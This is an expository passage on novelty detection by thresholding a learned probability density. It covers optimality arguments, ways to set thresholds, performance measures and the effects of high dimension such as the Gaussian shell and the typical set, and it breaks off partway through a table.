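# Flagging novel inputs by thresholding a learned probability density

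## What the method does and the terms it uses

Novelty detection is the task of telling whether a new input comes from the same source as a system's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution, and all others are called novel or, equivalently, out-of-distribution. One long-standing approach fits a probability density to model how the training data are spread over the space of possible inputs, then flags any new input where that density is low.

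The approach suits problems with many normal examples and few abnormal ones. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2013), in *Extending the Generalised Pareto Distribution for Novelty Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces*, give jet engines and hospital patients as cases. Failures are rare and poorly understood, and two engines of the same class can vibrate quite differently, so engineers model only normal behaviour and treat departures from it as suspect. Two papers were already using the idea in 1994. Roberts and Tarassenko's *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* applied it to epileptic seizures, and Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* used it to assess the novelty of inputs to a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Bishop also gave the standard justification, which is that a density threshold is the best possible rule when novel inputs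 are spread evenly over the input space. The rule is still in use. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), for example, benchmarks it alongside other methods on recordings of brain activity. Its reputation has suffered, though, because neural networks that model images often give unfamiliar pictures a higher density than familiar ones. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, call such densities "notoriously unreliable" for detecting novel inputs.

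### Why a classifier needs a separate check

A classifier estimates the probability of each of its labels given an input. These probabilities must add up to one, so a network with labels only for cats and dogs will divide its confidence between the two even when the picture shows a lorry. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that would exploit this and found pictures that no human could recognise but that leading networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence.

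A classifier can also be confident about ordinary pictures that belong to none of its classes. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 0.949 on new photographs from that set and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers. They also proved that ReLU networks, a very common type whose output is made up of linear pieces, become overconfident far from the training data. If almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger factor, it eventually stays within one linear piece. From then on, the top class's lead over the others grows in proportion to the factor, and the confidence tends to 1. They acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range.

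In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the classifier's confidence as a baseline novelty score for other methods to beat, but warned that the raw number is misleading when viewed alone. A density model provides a check that does not depend on the classifier. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reasoned that where the density of training inputs is low, the classifier probably had too few examples to learn from, so the system should decline to make a prediction.

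### Fitting, scoring and flagging

The procedure begins with a set of training inputs x₁, …, x_N and a family of densities p(x; θ), where θ stands for the adjustable parameters. Training picks the θ that maximises the average log density of the training inputs,

(1/N) · [log p(x₁; θ) + … + log p(x_N; θ)].

The method fits the density model by maximum likelihood estimation, without using labels. Up to sampling error, this also minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model, a standard measure of mismatch, because the divergence equals the negative average log-likelihood plus a constant that depends only on the data.

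A new input x then gets a novelty score, s(x) = log p(x; θ). The logarithm preserves the ranking of inputs and turns a product of thousands of small factors into a manageable sum. Papers in this field usually call the score the log-likelihood, where "likelihood" means the density or probability that a trained model gives to one input. Sign conventions vary. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses −log p(x), so a high score means the input is novel.

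Finally, the system flags x if s(x) falls below a threshold. Without novel examples, one can choose the threshold only by how often it flags normal inputs by mistake. To relate the threshold to this rate exactly, Clifton and colleagues define G(y) as the probability that a random draw from the model has a density of y or less. A density threshold κ with G(κ) = 0.05 then flags 5% of normal inputs if the model is right. The model is never quite right, so practitioners usually set the threshold from real data instead. They score in-distribution inputs that were kept out of training and choose the threshold so that 95% of them pass, a convention that *AP-OOD* (2026) describes as typical.

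The batch used to set the threshold is kept out of training because models give their own training data somewhat higher densities than fresh data from the same source. A threshold set on training scores would therefore produce more false alarms than intended. In *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) describe the extreme case: if nothing restrains it, maximum likelihood pushes a sufficiently flexible model towards spikes on the training points and zero density everywhere else. Every new input would then look novel, though real models stop far short of that.

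### Density and probability

A density is probability per unit of volume. Summing it over a region gives a probability, but the density itself can exceed 1. For example, a quantity spread evenly between 0 and ½ has density 2 there. The probability that a continuous quantity takes any one exact value is zero, however high the density at that value. Density also depends on units. Measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres divides every density by 100, so the threshold must be divided by 100 too.

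Digital images need an extra step because pixel values are whole numbers, and a continuous density could grow without limit at those exact values. Nalisnick and colleagues add a small amount of random noise to each image during training, which approximates summing the density over a small region and brings the output closer to a true probability. For text and other discrete data, the model gives a probability directly, and the same score-and-threshold rule applies.

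The standard normal distribution illustrates the procedure in one dimension. Its density, p(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π), peaks at about 0.399 when x = 0 and falls symmetrically on either side. The least dense 5% of outcomes lie beyond ±1.96, where the density is about 0.058. Flagging x when p(x) < 0.058, or equivalently when log p(x) < −2.84, therefore gives a 5% false alarm rate. This rule flags an input of 2.5, which has density 0.018, but never flags an input of 0, even if it came from a different distribution.

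The share of novel inputs that the rule flags depends on where they fall. If they come from a normal distribution centred on 3, with the same width as the familiar distribution, the rule flags the roughly 85% that lie beyond 1.96. If they come from a normal distribution centred on 0 with half that width, the rule flags only about one in 10,000, because nearly all of them fall where familiar inputs are densest.

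### Models that supply a density

A kernel estimate places a small bump, often a normal curve, on every training point and averages the bumps. The bump's width controls how far each point's influence reaches.

A Gaussian mixture adds up a limited number of normal distributions, each with its own centre, shape and weight. Clifton and colleagues used 400 of these distributions to model normal patients in their monitoring study. Roberts and Tarassenko added distributions to their mixture during training, when they applied the same threshold they later used to screen new data.

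The remaining families are deep generative models, neural networks that represent the distribution of their data and from which one can draw new examples. An autoregressive model breaks an input into its separate values and predicts each from those before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

For an image, this means predicting the pixels one after another, as PixelCNN does. Each factor is a simple one-dimensional distribution, so their product can be computed exactly.

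A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates data from a short hidden code z, which a decoder network turns into an image with some noise added. The density of an image is a sum over every code that might have produced it, and nobody can compute that sum exactly. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes a distribution q(z) of plausible codes for the image, which gives

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

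The first term on the right, where E is the average over q, rewards codes that reproduce the image. The second penalises proposals that differ from the code distribution p(z), which is fixed in advance. A VAE thus gives only a lower bound on the log density, and Duarte and colleagues note that the gap may be large. The gap would matter less for novelty detection if it were the same for every input, but it need not be.

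A normalizing flow uses an invertible function f to turn each input into a point of the same dimension in a latent space, where the points should follow a simple distribution q, usually a standard normal. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density exactly:

log p(x) = log q(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|.

Here J(x), the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. The first term, the latent density term, gives the density of the simple distribution at f(x). The second, the volume term, corrects for how f stretches or squeezes space around x. In one dimension, if the data are normal with a standard deviation of 2, the right function is f(x) = x/2. This function halves lengths, so the volume term multiplies the density by ½.

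Computing a determinant for thousands of dimensions is normally slow. Flows such as Glow avoid this by leaving half of the values unchanged at each layer, and scaling and shifting the other half by amounts that a network computes from the unchanged half. The log determinant of such a layer is the sum of the log scale factors.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to data in gradual steps, and generates new examples by denoising pure noise. The usual training objective gives a lower bound on the log density, as with a VAE. A trained diffusion model also defines a smooth, deterministic path from each input to a point in the noise, so it can be used as a continuous normalizing flow. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) do this in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* to compute log densities that are exact up to the accuracy of the numerical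 solver.

Generative adversarial networks produce convincing images but don't provide a way to compute the density of a given input, so researchers rarely use them for this method.

### Measures of performance

At a given threshold, the false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that the system flags, and the detection rate is the share of novel inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces both. Plotting one against the other over all thresholds produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random in-distribution input scores as more familiar than a random novel one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the one-dimensional example, novel inputs centred on 3 give an AUROC of 0.97, while those in the narrow band around 0 give 0.30. A value below 0.5 means that the score usually ranks novel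 inputs as more familiar than in-distribution ones.

A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still miss most novel inputs at a given threshold. When Hein and colleagues used their CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence to pick out images of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.850. At the threshold that passed 95% of CIFAR-10 images, 78.3% of the house numbers also passed, so the detector caught under 22% of them. Their table lists the 78.3% as a "false positive rate" because they count in-distribution inputs as the positive class. AUROC also does not reflect how common novel inputs are. If one input in a hundred is novel, a detector with an 85% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate raises nearly six false alarms for every true one.

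Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 log of the density, divided by the number of values in the input, so a lower score means a higher density. For ordinary images with 256 brightness levels, a model that treated all levels as equally likely would score 8. The Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.386 on its training images and 3.464 on new images from the same dataset. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this difference of 0.078 adds up to about 240 bits over a whole image, a factor of 2²⁴⁰ in density.

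### The image sets

Most of the experiments on images draw on five public collections.

| Set | Contents | Format |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, such as dogs, horses and trucks | 32 × 32 pixels, colour |
| SVHN | Photographs of house numbers | 32 × 32 pixels, colour |
| FashionMNIST | Pictures of clothing, shoes and bags | 28 × 28 pixels, grey |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28 pixels, grey |
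| CelebA | Photographs of celebrities' faces | Colour, resized to suit the experiment |

In a typical test, researchers train a density model on one image dataset, then score held-out images from that dataset and images from a second dataset, which serve as the novel inputs. A density model accepts inputs of only one fixed size, so researchers usually pair CIFAR-10 with SVHN, and FashionMNIST with MNIST. The training dataset is named first, so in "CIFAR-10 against SVHN" the model is trained on CIFAR-10 and the house numbers in SVHN are the novel inputs.

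## Why a density threshold is the best rule against evenly spread novelty

A density model describes only familiar inputs, but whether a given input is probably novel also depends on how common novel inputs are and how many of them fall near it. A density threshold therefore implicitly assumes something about novel inputs, usually that they are equally likely to fall anywhere in the region of possible inputs. A short proof shows that no other rule does better if this assumption is true and the density is correct.

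### Bishop's argument from Bayes' rule

Let p(x) be the density of in-distribution inputs, let the reference density q(x) describe novel ones, and let α be the share of all inputs that are novel. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an input at x is novel:

P(novel | x) = α q(x) / [α q(x) + (1 − α) p(x)].

Bishop's argument in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, which Järve and colleagues restate, takes q(x) to be constant over a region of input space and zero elsewhere. If the region has volume V and contains all the familiar data, q(x) equals 1/V throughout it. Only p(x) now varies from one input to another, so the probability of novelty rises as p(x) falls. It passes one half where

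p(x) = α / [(1 − α) V].

Flagging every input below this density produces the fewest mistakes on average. If missing a novel input is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is still a threshold on p(x), but the threshold is ten times higher.

For example, suppose familiar inputs follow the standard normal distribution and novel ones are uniform between −10 and 10, so that q(x) = 0.05. If half of all inputs are novel, the threshold is 0.05 and the rule flags everything beyond ±2.04. It catches about 80% of novel inputs and falsely flags about 4% of familiar ones. If only one input in 1,000 is novel, the threshold drops to 0.00005 and the rule flags only inputs beyond ±4.24. It still catches 58% of novel inputs, and it falsely flags only about one familiar input in 45,000.

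An engineer rarely knows α and often has only a vague idea of V. These quantities affect the threshold but not how the rule ranks inputs, so the engineer can instead set the threshold by choosing an acceptable false alarm rate.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in hypothesis testing, gives the rule that detects the largest share of novel inputs at a fixed false alarm rate when p(x) and q(x) are both known. The rule is to flag x whenever the likelihood ratio r(x) = q(x)/p(x) exceeds some cut-off t.

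To see why, let A be the region that this rule flags, and let B be any other region with the same false alarm rate or a lower one. Inputs that fall in both regions, or in neither, make no difference to the comparison. That leaves the part of A outside B and the part of B outside A. Write P for the probability that a familiar input lands in a region and Q for the probability that a novel one does. Everywhere in A, q(x) is more than t times p(x), and everywhere outside A it is at most t times p(x). Also, the part of B outside A can't hold more familiar inputs than the part of A outside B, because B's false alarm rate would then be the higher one. Putting these together gives

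Q(B outside A) ≤ t · P(B outside A) ≤ t · P(A outside B) ≤ Q(A outside B).

So switching from A to B never gains novel inputs overall.

When q(x) is constant, the likelihood ratio is a constant divided by p(x), so a high ratio means a low density. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, put this in terms of level sets, the sets of points whose density exceeds a given value. If novel inputs have constant density, it is optimal to accept the inputs inside a level set and flag the rest. This holds at every false alarm rate, so no other detector's ROC curve can rise above that of the density threshold. Ranking inputs by density therefore also gives the highest possible AUROC, as Järve and colleagues point out.

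Uniform novelty is sufficient for this result but not necessary. Järve and colleagues show that density ranking is optimal whenever the likelihood ratio depends on x only through p(x) and falls as p(x) rises. Any two points with the same familiar density must then have the same novel density. Suppose familiar inputs are standard normal and novel ones come from a normal distribution with the same centre but twice the width. The likelihood ratio grows with distance from 0, so a density threshold is still the best rule.

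If the novel inputs instead come from a normal distribution of the same width centred on 3, the condition fails. The points 2.5 and −2.5 have the same familiar density, but novel inputs are over three million times denser at 2.5 than at −2.5. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best rule flags only points above 1.645 and catches 91% of novel inputs, while the density threshold catches 85%. The density threshold does far worse when novel inputs bunch around 0 with half the familiar width. At the same false alarm rate, the best rule then flags a thin band around 0 and catches 10% of novel inputs, while the density threshold catches about one in 10,000.

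Scott and Blanchard conclude that density level sets can perform arbitrarily poorly when novel inputs are far from uniform and overlap heavily with familiar ones. They also say that most work on novelty detection implicitly assumes uniform novelty. Their remedy needs an additional sample, an unlabelled batch in which some inputs are novel and nobody knows which. If α is the share of novel inputs in the batch, the batch has density m(x) = (1 − α) p(x) + α q(x), and dividing by p(x) gives

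m(x)/p(x) = (1 − α) + α · q(x)/p(x).

The left-hand side increases with the likelihood ratio, so thresholding it gives the optimal rule even though q(x) and α are unknown. In practice, one trains a classifier to tell the clean training set from the batch. This can detect novel inputs even where familiar ones are densest, because the batch will contain more points there than expected.

The method depends on having a batch whose novelties resemble those to come. Estimation also gets harder as α shrinks, and if α is zero, the two distributions are identical and the classifier could learn an arbitrary rule. For that case, Scott and Blanchard suggest mixing a small proportion of uniformly distributed artificial points into the batch. Any real novelties in the batch outweigh the artificial points, and if there are none, the classifier roughly applies an ordinary density threshold.

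### The smallest region that holds 95% of the data

One can also justify the threshold without treating novel inputs as random draws. If a detector must accept 95% of familiar inputs, it seems sensible to accept as little else as possible, which means choosing the smallest region that holds 95% of the probability. Statisticians call such regions minimum-volume sets, and *Learning Minimum Volume Sets* (Scott and Nowak, 2006) studies them.

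No region that holds at least 95% of the probability has a smaller volume than a level set that holds exactly 95%. Let γ be the density at the level set's edge. Any other region that holds at least 95% can be formed by removing some points from the level set and adding points from outside it to make up the lost probability. The removed points have a density of at least γ, so removing probability m frees a volume of at most m/γ. The added points have a density of at most γ, so recovering m takes a volume of at least m/γ. The other region's volume is therefore at least as large as the level set's.

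For the standard normal distribution, the level set that holds 95% of the probability is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, which has length 3.92. An interval that leaves out 1% on the left and 4% on the right also holds 95%, but it has length 4.08. A level set can also have several pieces. If half the data are normal around −5 and half around 5, both with standard deviation 1, the smallest region holding 95% consists of two intervals with a total length of 7.84. The shortest single interval holding 95% has length 13.29. Most of it is empty, and using it would mean accepting an input at 0, which resembles nothing in the data.

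This is the Neyman–Pearson result in another form. If novel inputs are uniform over a region of volume V, a detector lets through a share of them equal to the volume it accepts divided by V. Minimising the accepted volume is therefore the same as maximising the detection of uniform novelty.

A practical advantage of this formulation is that the user specifies a probability, such as 95%, instead of a density. Scott and Nowak point out that a change of units rescales every density but leaves the minimum-volume set unchanged. More drastic changes of coordinates can alter which region is smallest. The set also need not be unique. If the data are uniform between 0 and 1, any part of the interval with total length 0.95 is a minimum-volume set, and the density provides no basis for choosing among them.

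### From the true density to an estimate

All of these proofs use the true density, which nobody has. Statisticians call thresholding a fitted density the plug-in approach, and it works if the estimate is good enough. Suppose the estimate is within ε of the true density everywhere. The estimated and true rules can then give different answers for an input only if its true density is within ε of the threshold. For the standard normal distribution with a threshold of 0.058 and an ε of 0.005, this can happen only for inputs between about 1.92 and 2.01 on either side of 0, so the estimated rule's false alarm rate is between roughly 4.4% and 5.5%.

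With more training data, ε gets smaller and the disputed area shrinks toward the boundary. The estimated region then converges to the true level set, a property statisticians call consistency. The argument fails if the density is exactly flat at the threshold, because a patch of inputs then stays in dispute however small ε becomes. Consistency also doesn't determine how much data is needed, which can grow very fast with the number of dimensions.

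Scott and Nowak describe plug-in methods, which estimate the density and then threshold it, as more popular in practice, but note that the proofs for them typically assume the density is smooth everywhere. Estimating the region directly requires assumptions only near its boundary and avoids the harder problem of estimating the whole density.

Their own method starts from a fixed family of candidate regions, such as those made by joining cells of a histogram. It picks the smallest candidate whose share of the training data is at least the target minus a tolerance φ, which allows for sampling error. For a finite family of K candidates and n training inputs, they set

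φ = √[(ln K + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)].

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen region is no larger than the smallest candidate that truly meets the target, and its true probability is at most 2φ below the target. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 training inputs and δ = 0.05, φ is about 0.023, so a region chosen with a target of 95% holds at least 90.4% of the probability, whatever distribution the data came from. This guarantee is stronger than consistency because it applies to a specific sample size, but it compares the region only with the other candidates. If none of them fits the data well, the chosen region won't either. Scott and Nowak therefore let the set of candidates grow with the sample, slowly enough to control sampling error, and prove consistency for every distribution.

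Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, turn the problem into ordinary classification. They label the training inputs as real, draw artificial inputs from a reference distribution, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. Let h(x) be the density of the real data relative to the reference, and let s be the weight of the real data in the mixture. The probability that an input at x is real is

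s h(x) / [s h(x) + 1 − s],

which exceeds one half exactly when h(x) exceeds (1 − s)/s. Choosing s therefore amounts to choosing a density threshold. This is essentially Bishop's calculation with artificial inputs in the place of novel ones. Steinwart and colleagues prove that a support vector machine trained this way, with a suitably flexible kernel, converges to the correct level set as the samples grow.

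The reference distribution need not be uniform. Steinwart and colleagues stress that choosing it is part of defining what counts as an anomaly, and that common density estimators use the uniform distribution by default. Smola, Song and Teo (2009), in *Relative Novelty Detection*, likewise observe that any search for low-density regions depends on the underlying measure of the space. An engineer who knows roughly what faults look like can draw artificial inputs that resemble them.

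Their approach also makes it possible to compare detectors without any novel examples. The most natural measure of error is the volume on which the estimated and true level sets disagree, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the true set. Steinwart and colleagues use the classifier's error rate instead. With ρ = (1 − s)/s, this is

(false alarm rate + ρ × share of the reference accepted) / (1 + ρ).

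One can estimate the false alarm rate from held-out data and the accepted share from fresh artificial draws.

They used this measure to compare four methods on 16 months of outgoing network traffic from one computer, with each hour summarised by 12 numbers. A Gaussian mixture and their support vector machine scored almost identically, and both did much better than a single Gaussian and a one-class support vector machine at nearly every threshold. They acknowledge that using a uniform reference distribution may have put the one-class machine at a disadvantage, because that method doesn't use a reference distribution. The test measured how tightly each method enclosed normal traffic, not how many attacks it would have caught.

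Schölkopf and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, introduced that one-class machine as an extension of the support vector machine to unlabelled data. It learns a function that should be positive in a region holding most of the data and negative elsewhere,

f(x) = a₁ k(x₁, x) + … + a_N k(x_N, x) − b,

where k measures the similarity between two inputs and b is an offset. The weights a₁, …, a_N add up to one, and many of them are usually zero. The training inputs with non-zero weights are the support vectors. The user sets a parameter ν between 0 and 1, which caps the share of training inputs that may fall outside the region and is also the minimum share that become support vectors. When ν reaches 1, all the weights are equal, and with a Gaussian similarity function the machine becomes a kernel density estimate with a threshold. With smaller values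 of ν, it resembles a kernel estimate that keeps only some of its bumps. Scott and Nowak cite a proof by Vert and Vert that the one-class machine also yields a consistent estimate of a density level set.

Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, had earlier looked for the smallest sphere that encloses most of the data, after mapping the data into a space where a sphere can correspond to a more complicated shape in the original space. Removing a training input that isn't a support vector leaves the sphere unchanged, so the share of training inputs that are support vectors estimates the share of familiar inputs the detector will wrongly reject. They note that the same method can't estimate how many novel inputs the detector will wrongly accept, because that requires assumptions about what those inputs are like.

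### Setting the threshold from held-out scores

Held-out data can guarantee an exact false alarm rate, even when the density model is wrong. Suppose that 999 held-out inputs and one new input come from the same source and are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. If no two scores tie, the new input's score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. It falls below the tenth-lowest held-out score exactly when it is among the ten lowest scores overall, so flagging anything below that threshold gives a false alarm rate of 10/1,000, or 1%. With n held-out inputs and the k-th lowest score as the threshold, the rate is k/(n + 1).

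This argument holds however the scores were computed, provided that the model was fixed before it scored the held-out inputs. But the 1% is an average over possible held-out sets. A particular set of 999 may produce a threshold that is somewhat too strict or too lenient, and about 95% of the time the long-run rate will lie between 0.5% and 1.7%. The guarantee fails if the inputs are not exchangeable. For example, a sensor that drifts with age produces readings that no longer match the held-out set, and a thousand frames from one video provide much less information than a thousand unrelated photographs.

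An overall false alarm rate of 1% can also hide large differences between situations. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) treats novelty detection as testing whether a new observation comes from the same distribution as a reference sample, and also considers a conditional version of the problem. Its example is the number of bicycles rented at different times of day. A count that is normal for the evening rush could be very strange at four in the morning, but a single threshold on the count would treat both the same way. The overall false alarm rate could be exactly as intended even if nearly all the false alarms came from the busiest hours.

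The guarantee also doesn't ensure detection. If the score were a random number unrelated to the input, the same procedure would still give a false alarm rate of 1%, but it would flag only 1% of novel inputs. A score that tended to be higher for novel inputs than for familiar ones would flag even fewer. The false alarm rate depends only on familiar inputs, which are available for testing, so a detector can meet its false alarm target on every check and still miss almost all novel inputs. The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees a good detection rate only if the density is accurate and the novel inputs are close enough to uniform.

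### When novel inputs are rare

The rarer novel inputs are, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms, even for a good detector. Suppose one input in 1,000 is novel, and a detector flags 90% of novel inputs and 1% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are novel and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 familiar inputs, so only 90 of its 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

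The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate. Guaranteeing a rate that low from ranks alone takes at least 1,109 held-out inputs, and the stricter threshold would normally reduce the detection rate.

Bishop's threshold accounts for this rarity. In the earlier example with uniform novelty between −10 and 10, a 1% false alarm rate means flagging everything beyond ±2.58. If one input in 1,000 is novel, this catches 74% of novel inputs, but only about 7% of the flags are correct. Bishop's threshold, at ±4.24, flags an input only when it is more likely to be novel than familiar. It catches 58% of novel inputs, and about 96% of its flags are correct. Setting this threshold requires estimating how common novel inputs are, which can't be done from held-out familiar data.

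## What high dimension does to densities and to their estimation

A density over CIFAR-10 images is a function on a space of 3,072 dimensions, and one-dimensional examples are a poor guide to such a space. Estimating a density there can take more data than anyone could collect. Even a density known exactly can be highest where data almost never fall. Near a thin surface, for example, the density can be arbitrarily high while the region holds almost no probability. The average score of a set of inputs can also depend more on how tightly the inputs cluster than on how well they match the training data.

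### The curse of dimensionality

A kernel estimate of the density at a point depends on the training inputs nearby, and in high dimensions there are hardly any. If the data are spread evenly over a cube, a smaller cube that holds 1% of them has sides 1% as long as the full cube's in one dimension, 63% in ten dimensions and 99.85% in 3,072. A neighbourhood big enough to contain a few training images would span almost the whole range of every pixel.

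Chen (2025), in *Density Estimation*, works out what this means for n training inputs in d dimensions. Bumps of width h blur the density, which adds a squared error proportional to h⁴. Narrow bumps catch few inputs, which adds a variance proportional to 1/(n·hᵈ). The best width balances the two and gives

mean squared error ∝ n^(−4/(4+d)).

Halving the error takes 2.4 times as much data in one dimension, 11 times as much in ten, and roughly 3 × 10²³¹ times as much in 3,072. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality.

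The number of points needed to estimate a density becomes unmanageable long before 3,072 dimensions. Silverman's *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* (1986) tabulates how many points it takes to estimate the density at the centre of a standard normal distribution with a relative mean squared error below 0.1, which allows a typical error of about 30%. It takes 4 points in one dimension, 19 in two, 768 in five and about 842,000 in ten. The online notes *The curse of dimensionality* use only the convergence rate, ignoring constant factors, and calculate that matching the accuracy of 100 points in one dimension takes about 63,000 in eight.

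A better estimator can't avoid this without further assumptions. The lecture notes *Kernel Density Estimation* prove that no method beats the rate for every density of a given smoothness. The proof starts with a uniform density on a cube, divides the cube into small cells and adds a slight ripple to each, either upright or inverted. With too few inputs per cell, nobody can tell which way most of the ripples go, and the errors add up. Dividing each axis into ten gives 10 cells in one dimension but 10³⁰⁷² in the space of CIFAR-10 images, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The bound applies to the hardest densities, though, and many are easier to estimate. For example, someone who knows that the data are normal only has to estimate means and covariances.

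Neural networks are subject to the same bound. Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam (2024), in *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation*, note that networks can match the best possible rate for densities of limited steepness, but that this rate would require an astronomical number of samples. Since deep generative models learn from a few million images or fewer, real images must have some structure that makes their density easier to estimate than in the general case.

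According to the manifold hypothesis, images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Vandermeulen and colleagues cite an estimate of 25 to 40 dimensions for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation* (2024) explains that when data lie on such a surface, the effective dimension can replace d in the rate. This greatly improves the rate, but if 25 or 40 replaced 3,072 in Chen's formula, halving the error would still take about 150 or 2,000 times as much data.

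Vandermeulen and colleagues also consider independence between distant pixels. In their model, pixels form overlapping groups whose members can depend on one another in any way. Two pixels that share no group are independent given the pixels that separate them. If the largest group has r pixels, the best rate depends on r instead of d. With groups of 5 × 5 pixels, r would be 25 for a greyscale picture of any size. As evidence that photographs behave roughly like this, they plot pairs of pixels from 100 CIFAR-10 images and find that the correlation within some pairs almost disappears once they fix the value of a neighbouring pixel. Such plots can't rule out subtler dependence.

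Their guarantee also limits only the total error over the whole space. An error that is small in total can still be very large at a particular point, and a novelty detector depends on the density at particular points, including ones far from any training data.

### The Gaussian shell and the typical set

Now suppose there is no estimation error at all. Let x have d independent standard normal coordinates, and let r be its distance from the centre. Its log density is

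log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − r²/2,

which is highest at the centre. But r² is a sum of d squares that average 1 each, so r² is close to d for nearly every draw. With d = 3,072, the typical distance is √3,072, or 55.4, and about 95% of draws lie between 54.0 and 56.8. Fewer than one in 100 trillion falls within 50 of the centre. The distribution looks like a thin, hollow shell, although its density has no hollow.

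The log density is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats higher at the centre than at radius 55.4. A nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits, so the difference is 0.72 bits per dimension. This is about nine times the gap of 0.078 between the average scores of training and new CIFAR-10 images under the Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues.

The shell forms because there is so little volume near the centre. Halfway to the shell, at radius 27.7, the density is about 10⁵⁰⁰ times as high as on the shell. But the surface area of a sphere in d dimensions grows as r^(d−1), so it is about 10⁹²⁴ times smaller at that radius, and draws from there are about 10⁴²⁴ times rarer.

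Information theorists describe the region where draws do fall as the typical set. The entropy of a distribution p, written H(p), is the average of −log p(x) over draws from p. For a small tolerance ε, the typical set contains every x for which

|−log p(x) − H(p)| ≤ ε.

It holds nearly all of the probability, and within it the log density is close to its average. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, show that the condition becomes

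½ · |d − r²/σ²| ≤ ε,

which describes a shell at radius σ√d. With σ = 1 and d = 3,072, a tolerance of 77 nats gives the range from 54.0 to 56.8. To illustrate this, they centre a normal distribution on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density of all, yet images drawn from the distribution never resemble it. They also build a novelty test on the idea.

The original definition of the typical set applies to long sequences of independent draws, whose average log density converges to a fixed value as the sequence grows. It also applies to a single normal vector with 3,072 independent coordinates, because the log density is a sum of 3,072 independent terms. The pixels of a photograph depend on one another, so the log densities of real images need not cluster as tightly around their average.

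The typical set, a thin shell, differs from the minimum-volume set. For a standard normal in 3,072 dimensions, the smallest region that holds 95% of the probability is the solid ball of radius 56.6, including the centre. The part within 54.0 of the centre makes up only about one part in 10⁶² of the ball's volume, so accepting it barely raises the chance of missing a novel input drawn from a uniform distribution. In a box that runs from −10 to 10 along every axis, a uniform draw typically lies 320 from the centre, where a density threshold easily flags it. The optimality proof remains correct, but in high dimensions it concerns novel inputs that look like random noise. The threshold accepts every novel input that lies closer to the centre than the shell.

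Concentration also affects training, because a model gets no direct evidence about the density where no training inputs fall. *Learning Energy-Based Models in High-Dimensional Spaces with Multi-scale Denoising Score Matching* (2019) describes this problem in denoising score matching, which adds random noise to the training inputs and fits the slope of the log density at the resulting points. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each of 3,072 values, almost every noisy point lies between 5.3 and 5.8 from the original. The fit is therefore good only in a thin shell around each training input, and the paper proposes training with noise of several sizes to fix this.

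### Entropy and the average score

A whole dataset can score highly because its members cluster tightly, even if they come from the wrong distribution. Let q be the distribution that supplies the inputs and p the density that scores them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over draws from q. Rearranging gives

E_q[log p(x)] = E_q[log q(x)] − KL(q ‖ p) = −KL(q ‖ p) − H(q),

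where E_q is the average over draws from q. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, used this standard identity to explain why novel images can outscore familiar ones. The divergence measures how badly the model fits the inputs. The entropy H(q) measures how spread out they are and has nothing to do with the model. It is the constant that maximum likelihood can ignore during training, but it matters as soon as one compares two datasets.

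If p is exactly right for the familiar data, their divergence is zero and their average score is −H(p). Novel data then score higher on average whenever

KL(q ‖ p) + H(q) < H(p).

This happens in the earlier example where both distributions are normal with the same centre but the novel one is half as wide. In nats per dimension, the quantities are:

| | Familiar data (standard deviation 1) | Novel data (standard deviation 0.5) |
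|---|---|---|
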